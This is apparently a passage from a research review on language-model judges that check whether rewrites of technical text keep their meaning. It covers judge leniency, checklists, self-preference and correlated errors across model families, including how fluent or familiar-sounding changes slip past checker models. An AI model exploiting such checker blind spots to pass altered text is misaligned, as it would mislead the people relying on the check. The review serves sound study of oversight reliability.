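A bigger gap is that the experiment included no faithful full paraphrases. The only passages that the judges should have approved were near-copies with a different heading. If the checklist made a judge reject every substantially reworded passage, the judge would approve all of the near-copies and none of the altered passages, as Qwen did. The experiment therefore shows that the checklist reduces false approvals, but not how many false rejections it causes. Measuring that would require faithful paraphrases, which someone would have to check carefully because Gemma's rewrites often changed something else.

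The study also used a single rewriter, and a single annotator chose the edits. The edits were deliberately clear, so the rates don't measure how often judges approve drift in ordinary editing. Presenting three candidates together may also have affected the results, since a change from "often" to "always" could look trivial next to a flat denial of the source. All three conditions included the denial, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them, but a judge shown one rewrite at a time might be stricter.

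Gemma was both the rewriter and the most lenient judge, but its leniency may not come from favouring its own text. It approved 34 of the 76 bare edits (45%), although it had not written those passages, while the next most lenient judge, DeepSeek, approved 16%. Rewriting also raised DeepSeek's false approvals by more than Gemma's.

Gemma's approval rate had less room to rise because it had already approved so many bare edits. Of the bare edits that each judge had rejected, Gemma approved a little under two thirds after rewriting, DeepSeek about 70%, Qwen about 35% and GLM about 23%. Since DeepSeek's share was higher than Gemma's, the comparison still shows no sign that Gemma favours its own text, but the much lower shares for Qwen and GLM mean it doesn't rule this out. The experiment had only one rewriter, so it can't separate favour towards Gemma's text from general leniency towards rewritten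 text. Separating them would require every judge to assess text from several rewriters.

### Steady judges that miss stronger claims

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still overlook changes of meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured steadiness and sensitivity separately. Let $J(x)$ be a judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $J(Tx)$ its verdict after an edit $T$. Then

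$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ for harmless edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that change the claim}.$$

A good judge has high values of both, whereas one that always returns the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$.

The judges graded whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits widened the scope of a claim, and others strengthened it without widening its scope. Each judge gave a score, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. At those cut-offs, the seven judges kept their verdicts on an average of 94.5% of the harmless edits ($S$ = 0.945), but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have altered them ($R$ = 0.319). The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of those edits.

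| Edit | Share of edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 0.445 |
| Claim extended to another domain | 0.445 |
| Condition removed | 0.379 |
| One observation restated as a standing property | 0.358 |
| Wider population | 0.299 |
| Intensifier added | 0.235 |
| Hedge removed | 0.210 |
| Harmless edits (average) | 0.055 |

The judges reacted least to missing hedges. Belem and colleagues found that most models often make hedged findings more certain, so judges seem to be weakest at detecting one of the most common kinds of drift.

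These rates probably understate how well a judge would do if it could compare a rewrite with its source. Chen and colleagues' judges had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, which is harder than detecting that "may" has disappeared. A judge could also detect a change but rate it too small to alter its verdict. Both studies tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, which reacted to about 25% of Chen and colleagues' edits and caught 84% of Kaliutau's bare ones. The edits were different, so the comparison is rough, but having the original passage probably helped.

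Chen and colleagues also found it hard to produce edits that preserve a sentence's meaning. Three people compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits intended to change the claim, but only 96 of the 190 intended to preserve it passed the checks. The model that generated the edits had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is often observed", which add a claim that the evidence does not support. Rewording the prompt three times did not stop this. A program that searched for such phrases worked much better. Most annotators thought the claim had changed in 67% of padded sentences without the program and 11% with it. A test of false rejections needs the same care, because otherwise it will count some correct rejections as errors.

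Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that asking for accuracy has opposite effects on scope and strength, which would explain why doing so made overgeneralised summaries more common in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. But the results section of Chen and colleagues' paper lists these effects as not yet measured, so a checker comparing the abstract with the paper should reject the abstract's sentence about them.

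Models that judge feedback on code also lean towards approval. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models assessed feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They identified more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Assessing feedback on code is a different task from comparing two texts, but the result is another reason not to accept a model's approval without checking it.

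### Order, format and repeated calls

A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to meaning. Kaliutau cites Kumar, Rathore and Moitra's *All Verdicts Are Not Equal* (2026) as showing that verdicts can change with formatting, the order of the texts, or when the same call is repeated. Other studies suggest how large these effects are, though their judges mostly chose the better of two answers instead of comparing meanings.

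The effect of order varies between models. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges, found that two widely deployed ones almost always repeated their verdicts (consistency above 0.95) but were severely biased towards one position. Such a judge can look very reliable to someone who only presents the texts in one order. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, which covers five judges, format had a much larger effect than order. Style bias, which mostly favoured text with headings and other markup over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. It therefore makes sense to strip the formatting from both texts before comparing them, unless the formatting carries meaning, as in a table or an equation.

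Style can sway judges more generally. In Datta and Baitalik's *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026), the judge preferred the more assertive of two equally correct answers in 1,276 of 1,280 cases.

A model judge's individual verdicts can change between runs even when its average score barely moves. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran the judge of the Arena-Hard benchmark without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. These changes mostly cancel out in a ranking of models, but an author checking whether one paragraph kept its meaning relies on a single verdict, which might change on the next run.

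A judge's verdicts also vary more when its instructions are reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 judges' agreement across reworded requests with their agreement across identical ones. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task where judges rated items on a scale and by 0.057 or less on the others. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a judge can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming less consistent across reworded prompts. A user deciding how far to trust a verdict should therefore reword the prompt as well as repeat the call.

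Repeating a call helps only with errors that vary from call to call. Suppose a judge misses 30% of changed rewrites, and the user rejects a rewrite if any of three calls raises an objection. All three calls will miss a changed rewrite only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time if the misses are independent, but still 30% of the time if the judge always misses the same rewrites. Real judges fall between these two cases. Kaliutau made only one call per passage and condition, so we can't tell from his counts which of DeepSeek's 60 false approvals would have varied from call to call. But the checklist removed nearly all of them without repeated calls, which suggests that the question caused much of the problem.

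### Asking about named commitments

Asking about overall meaning can lead the judge to weigh what has changed against what has stayed the same. If a rewrite keeps nine of a passage's ten commitments, its overall meaning is arguably much the same. DeepSeek's approval of "always" was therefore a defensible answer to a loose question. The checklist replaced that question with a stricter one, under which a rewrite fails if it breaks even one commitment.

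The checklist also directs the judge's attention. Words such as "often" and "roughly" are easy to skip when every sentence is new, but a judge told to compare frequencies has to look for them. Kaliutau's checklist both named the kinds of change and raised the standard, so we can't tell from his experiment how much each part contributed.

His list was generic. A more specific one would come from the source itself. For the invented result about refusals, the questions might include:

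- Did refusals rise in three of the five open-weight models, according to the rewrite?
- Does the rewrite give the rise as about 8 points, rather than exactly 8 points or 8 percent?
- Does it state that nobody tested closed models?

The polished version from earlier, which dropped "three of five" and "about", should fail the first two questions and pass the third. Each answer concerns a few words, so the judge can quote them and a reader can quickly check the quotation. According to *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents software for building such checklists, yes-or-no questions also avoid the order bias that arises when a judge compares two answers and the subjectivity of an overall score.

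Putting many questions in one prompt can bring back some of the leniency. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 57 rules of conduct for AI systems, based on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each judge assessed 500 conversations, once with all the rules in a single call and once with a separate call for each rule. The two methods gave significantly different verdicts for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and in almost all of these cases the single call was more lenient.

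In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but flagged no violations when given all 57 rules. Requiring the judge models to record a verdict on every rule before the overall one did not reliably help, as it made three of them more consistent with their separate verdicts and two less so.

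This suggests asking about each commitment in a separate call. The evidence is indirect, because rules of conduct are more open to interpretation than whether a rewrite kept the word "about", and no answer key showed which verdicts were right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also uses separate calls by default, to avoid halo effects, in which an overall impression affects the verdict on each criterion. Halo effects are a risk here because a fluent rewrite will nearly always make a good overall impression.

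*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) examined judges rating answers to a wide range of requests and found that checklists helped only in some cases. A good answer to an open request can take many forms, so it is hard to list in advance what it must contain. Checklists should work better for rewrites, because the source text determines what belongs on the list.

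Asking more questions also creates more chances for a false rejection. If a judge wrongly objects to 2% of intact commitments, and the errors are independent, it will reject a faithful rewrite with 20 commitments

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

of the time. The same arithmetic may explain part of another of Liao, Nadeem and colleagues' results, that a judge's overall verdict disagreed with its separate verdicts more often as the number of rules grew, since one stray objection among the separate calls is enough to cause a disagreement. For someone polishing a paper, a 33% rate of false alarms is tolerable as long as the judge names the commitment it objects to, because the author can then compare two phrases instead of rereading the whole passage.

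## Why does a checker from the same model family miss the rewriter's errors?

Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so a checker may overlook the changes that a rewriter from its own family is prone to make. Models also favour text that they or related models wrote, though later studies found a weaker preference than early ones did. For rewrites, shared mistakes are probably the bigger problem, but nearly all the evidence comes from other tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and medical images.

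The two causes, shared blind spots and self-preference, call for different remedies. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that both models miss no matter who wrote the text, and finding it requires information from outside both models. Self-preference is a checker's extra leniency towards text written by itself or by a model from the same family, and hiding where the text came from may reduce it.

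### What overlapping errors cost

Suppose two models judge the same list of claims, and a person looks only at the claims on which they disagree. The person will never see a false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let $r$ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of false agreement as

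$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. The first term is how often two independent models would both be wrong about the same claim. The second is the extra overlap from the models' tendency to fail on the same claims. The total can't exceed the error rate of the more accurate model, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than either one is wrong.

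The table works this out for one model that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%.

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

Both models are equally accurate in every row, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference. The middle row uses the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between open-weight models of the same family. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. A second type of classifier gave 0.42.

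Asking the same model again is the extreme case. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, against 0.591 for answers from different models. With correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ answers is only as good as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

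independent ones, so 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1. Verdicts on rewrites may vary more than these estimates did, but the result shows how little a user can gain by repeating a call.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option, using only the questions both got wrong so that shared correct answers wouldn't inflate the figure.

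| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The comparison with chance somewhat overstates how related the models' errors are, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Two people who had never met, if both answered wrongly, would also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the agreement, because good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

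Differences between pairs are more informative, because every pair answered the same questions. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each shared trait adds to the agreement rate. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. A typical unrelated pair agreed on about 40% of its shared errors, so a pair sharing both traits would agree on about 54%. On Helm, where many developers keep their architectures secret, a shared company added only 2.2 points.

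On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. The regression predicts 13.5 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, regardless of who made them. Some apparently unrelated models also made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

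They then used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. This method accepts wrong answers that match the judge's and rejects correct answers that don't. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones.

In Goel, Strüber and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the judges gave verdicts on written answers. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured each pair's similarity on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the probability for two independent models that are equally accurate. The similarity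 is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

which is 0 when the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but similarity and marks still had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

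Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike. Their similarity measure covers only multiple-choice answers, and they note that they have not shown that similarity to a judge causes the higher marks. Showing that would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it worse.

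### Where a shared blind spot could come from

Shared training data is the most obvious reason. If the papers a model family was trained on usually report a treatment's benefit without the conditions under which it holds, the rewriter may drop those conditions and the checker may accept the omission. The clearest evidence that training matters comes from image classifiers. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared models whose training differed by anything from a new random starting point to a different dataset. The more the training differed, the less often the models failed on the same images.

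The evidence for language models is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. But it measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can correlate even without shared data. For example, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

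A narrower explanation is that the checker and the rewriter share a base model. Developers often fine-tune several models from one pretrained network, and a weakness in that network can survive in all of them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) derives the effect mathematically. Let $q_B$ be the chance that a model fine-tuned from base $B$ gets a particular item wrong. If $k$ models come from the same randomly chosen base and their fine-tuning is independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is $\mathbb{E}[q_B^k]$. With a separate base for each, it is $(\mathbb{E}[q_B])^k$, which is never larger.

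Suppose that models built on half of all base models have a 20% chance of missing a dropped "about", and models built on the other half never miss it. The average chance is 10%, so two models with separately chosen bases both miss it $0.1^2 = 1\%$ of the time. Two models with the same base both miss it 2% of the time, because half of such pairs have a joint chance of $0.2^2 = 4\%$ and the rest have none. The paper adds that repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't remove a blind spot that comes from the base.

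The number of parameters two models share doesn't predict well how much their failures overlap. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) compared ways of adapting one base model to several language tasks. One method changed only 0.08% of the parameters and ordinary fine-tuning changed all of them, yet the failures of the resulting models overlapped about equally. Failures overlapped most among models that kept the whole base frozen.

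Similar tuning could also make two models' errors more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with capability in models tuned to follow instructions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge each other's solutions. They compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families before and after training for reasoning. After this training, the models solved problems better but accepted more of their own wrong solutions. The Qwen3 models also accepted more wrong solutions from each other.

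This doesn't prove that the training made the models lenient. A better solver fails mainly on harder problems, and wrong answers to hard problems may fool any judge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, all three models compared as both authors and checkers found errors more easily in the weakest author's work. Lu and colleagues' other result is harder to explain this way. Judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the judge and the solver came from different families.

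Tuning can also link models that don't share a base, because developers often train one model on another's output. According to *Preference Leakage* (2025), judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. The effect grows as the relation gets closer and as the synthetic share of the training data rises. Models from different companies can therefore share habits.

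Perhaps the explanation most specific to rewriting involves vague words. If the models in a family treat "often" and "always" as nearly equivalent, the rewriter will sometimes swap them and the checker will miss the swap. No study seems to have tested this directly. DeepSeek rated that change as minor in Kaliutau's experiment, but nobody checked whether DeepSeek makes it when rewriting.

The closest work, by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, found that both ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek interpret generics too broadly. If most models share this tendency, using a checker from a different family won't help. One could test this by asking each model what share of cases "often" or "most" covers, then seeing whether models with similar answers approve each other's substitutions.

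### Preference for a model's own text

Early users of model judges noticed that the judges tended to choose their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this tendency, now called self-preference, in a controlled experiment. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those by the other models and by people, and all three favoured their own.

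The researchers suspected that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised their own writing. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose or fell too. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author's name, then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name.

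Critics pointed out that a judge may prefer its own text because the text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with known answers. It found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified, but some harmful self-preference remained, mainly where the judge had answered the question wrong.

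*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier experiments and looked at cases where a judge's own answer was the worse of the two. It then replaced that answer with another model's equally bad answer, asked the judge again, and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answer with an average probability of 39.1%, but only 6.8 percentage points of that remained after subtracting the result for the other model's answer. Across all the experiments, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

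This is only partly reassuring for someone checking a rewrite. The judges still voted for many bad answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, and they did so almost as readily when another model had written the answer. This pattern could come from a weakness the models share or from questions that are hard for every model.

Some preference for related models does seem to remain. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models choose between answers from each pair of families. No judge saw text that it had written itself. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$. The researchers measured the preference of family $f$ as

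$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f),$$

which compares different judges on the same family's answers. The more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for others, mostly measured which family wrote better answers. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, when the corrected figure was the same for both. All four families favoured their relatives, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

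Familiarity may explain much of this. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges gave higher ratings to text they could easily predict (low-perplexity text), whether or not they had written it. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a judge gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability, on average, when the answer came from another model in its family rather than an unrelated one. Adding predictability to their statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%, though they don't claim that this proves a cause.

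If familiarity has the same effect on checks of meaning, a checker would be most lenient when a change in meaning also makes the sentence more conventional, as when "in three of the five open-weight models" becomes "in language models". Nobody seems to have tested this prediction either. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that most reported self-preference may come from flaws in measurement, and that the cause of any that remains is still contested.

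The problem persists even when the questions are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used checklist items that a program can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. For items that an output failed, they divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own output by how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

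On the coding test, most of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. On the simpler instructions, the ratios were closer to 1 and mostly not significant. The results were similar when judges assessed other models in their own family.

The two rates behind GPT-5's alarming ratio are both small, since 97% of its verdicts on the coding test were correct. The ratio also doesn't show favouritism in the ordinary sense. A model that misunderstands a task will write a bug into its code, and if it still misunderstands the task when it checks the code, it will probably judge the code correct. The same problem would arise if a rewriter and checker both misread a sentence in the source.

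Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one checklist item at a time. That is a small drawback to weigh against the leniency that Liao, Nadeem and colleagues observed when judges assessed many rules in one call.

### Telling a blind spot from a preference

The clearest evidence for shared blind spots comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered such questions, then each model judged the wrong answers from all six in a new session, without being told which model had written them. The judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for each judge's general leniency and how convincing each model's errors were.

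A judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own as when it came from another model. At those ratios, a judge that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

Jin and colleagues then hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem afresh. In 79% of cases it made the same error again, or one compatible with it. Self-preference can't explain that, because the model couldn't see its earlier answer. The models were fairly small and the task involved reading images rather than comparing two texts, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the method would. A researcher could put the same change of meaning into a rewrite by a model from the checker's family and into one by a person. The checker has a blind spot if it misses the change in both, and is showing a preference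 if it misses it only in the related model's rewrite.

Users can limit self-preference by starting the check in a new session and not saying who wrote the rewrite. It would be unwise to have another model reword the text to disguise its style, because the rewording might change the meaning.

None of this removes a blind spot. The judges in Jin and colleagues' experiment already worked without the author's name or the earlier conversation. Repeated judging and revision didn't help much either. After a model had used its own verdicts to revise its answers over five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still approved. A similar problem could arise when a model keeps revising a summary until that same model approves it.

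Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. For a rewrite, the equivalent is to ask how many models had a rise in refusals according to the text, rather than whether the rewrite is faithful. A program that compares numbers can also help, because it doesn't share a language model's tendencies.

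### The missing experiment on rewrites

Most of these studies measure whether two models fail on the same questions. An author choosing a checker needs a different quantity. For rewriter $i$ and checker $j$, it is

$$m_{ij} = \Pr(\text{checker } j \text{ approves the rewrite} \mid \text{rewriter } i \text{ changed the meaning}).$$

Overlap on quiz questions may be a poor guide to $m_{ij}$, because a model answering a quiz relies on what it learned in training, whereas a checker can read the source. A model that drops "about" while writing may well notice the loss when it compares the two sentences, so the quiz results could exaggerate the problem. Gorbett and colleagues, who had two models judge fixed claims, suspect the opposite, noting that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

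Measuring a family effect takes at least two rewriters and two checkers. Suppose checker A approves 40% of the rewrites that change the meaning from its own family and 30% of those from family B, while checker B approves 25% of family A's and 15% of its own family's. There is no family effect in this example, even though the highest approval rate is checker A's for its own family. Checker A's approval rate is 15 points higher than checker B's for both families' rewrites, and both checkers' approval rates are 10 points higher for family A's rewrites than for family B's.

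A search of the literature found no experiment that crosses rewriters with checkers on technical text, though one may exist. The nearest is Selvam and Ghosh's *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which concerns answers based on source passages. They changed one fact in the passages for each question, for example from a 48% rise in attendance at basketball games to a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and then each model checked all the answers against the original ones. For an answer $a$ written by model $g$, let $R_j(a)$ be 1 if judge $j$ reports an error and 0 otherwise. If $h$ and $k$ are the other two judges, the same-model effect for that answer is

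$$R_g(a) - \frac{R_h(a) + R_k(a)}{2}.$$

When answers repeated the planted error, judges reported errors in their own model's answers slightly less often than the other judges did, with an average difference of −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). Judges were therefore about as good as the other judges at catching these errors in their own model's answers.

That is good evidence against strong self-preference when a judge has the source. It doesn't rule out shared blind spots, because the planted errors did not come from the models' own habits. GPT-5.4 wrote "35%" because the altered passage contained that figure, and nothing about that error makes it hard for GPT-5.4 to detect. Jin and colleagues used errors that the models had made unprompted and found a large effect. Their result fits this explanation, although their models and task were also different.

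Selvam and Ghosh also report a result that may be more relevant to rewriting. Among answers that avoided the planted error, judges reported errors in their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to a mismatch between their labels, which cover only the planted error, and their instructions to the judges, which were to report any error. A reviewer checked 25 reports of errors in such answers and found that 22 were correct, because the answers contained other mistakes.

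But if most of these reports are correct, a judge that makes fewer of them about its own model's answers may be missing real errors that the model made by itself. The review was too small to settle this. It covered selected cases, and the reviewer found no missed errors in 31 answers that judges had passed. The experiment also used only one model from each developer, so it can't show how a model judges other models from the same family.

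A direct test on technical text would have several rewriters, including some from the same family, polish or summarise the same results. People would then mark where the meaning had changed, without knowing which model wrote each rewrite, and every checker would judge every rewrite. The rewrites that kept their meaning would give each checker's false rejection rate. Marking would take most of the work, but planted edits can't replace it because the experimenter chooses them, and the test is about changes that rewriters make on their own.

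## Does a checker from another family solve the problem?

A checker from another family helps, but less than its different origin suggests. It often catches errors that checkers from the rewriter's own family miss, though a checker's skill at the task seems to matter at least as much as its family. Models from different families also miss many of the same errors, because some errors are hard for every model to detect. None of the experiments below used rewrites of technical results. The closest asked models whether one text entails another, or whether a set of passages supports a claim.

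### Studies in which another family did better

The broadest evidence in favour comes from Lu and colleagues' study of 37 models. To measure how much a verifier helps, they imagined a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In the long run, the share of correct answers then equals the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The benefit is therefore

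$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver's accuracy}.$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Across nine sets of problems, gains tended to be largest when the verifier came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

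Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it. Checking a rewrite should be more like checking a Sudoku, because the checker can compare the rewrite with the source.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a small Gemini model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revise any solution that a reviewer rejected. The model got 52 right with no review, 58 when it reviewed its own work, and 64 when gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed it. The Gemini model was too strict with its own work. It caught more of the wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did (85% against 56%), but it also rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones, while gpt-oss-20b rejected one.

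The difference between 58 and 64 was not statistically significant. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, which lowers both of its rejection rates. A reviewer from a third family, Llama 3.1 8B, was too weak for the difference in family to help. It could solve almost none of the problems itself and did not change any final answers.

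It can also matter which model writes and which reviews. In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 competition problems and reviewed each other's programs. The reviewer could not run the code and returned either the original program or a corrected one. The table shows the percentage of final programs that passed the tests.

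| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse, breaking 13 working programs and repairing 3. If using a reviewer from another family were enough, both pairings should have helped. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at these problems, since it did slightly better alone than the best mixed pair. The broken programs are also a reason to have a checker report changes of meaning and leave the correction to the author.

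*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to checking prose. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 Korean texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. On the tutorials, reviewers from other companies did better than Claude in every condition, though Claude did best on the code.

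Song's result has some weaknesses. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The 56.7% came from the best of several possible pairings of the same runs, and the worst found 44.7%. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the run behind the 56.7% were in English, so Claude may have found more errors than it got credit for.

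The experiments by Tanveer, Xiang and colleagues, and Song can't separate the effect of a reviewer's family from the effect of its ability, because each family had only one or two reviewers. Ability clearly matters by itself. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), larger verifiers helped more, and the errors of larger generators were harder to detect. That paper used Llama 2 and Qwen 2 models, which are now outdated.

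### Less correlated errors, but nearly as many false agreements

Gorbett and colleagues measured error rates and error correlation separately. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its activations with two kinds of classifier, or probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the same activations.

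| Measure | Probe | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation | Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement | Mass-mean | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement | Logistic | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated. But false agreement fell by only about one point with one probe and rose by half a point with the other.

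The benefit was so small because, according to the false-agreement formula, correlation between the models' errors accounted for only about half of the false agreement. The rest came from the models' individual error rates and would remain even if their errors were independent. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

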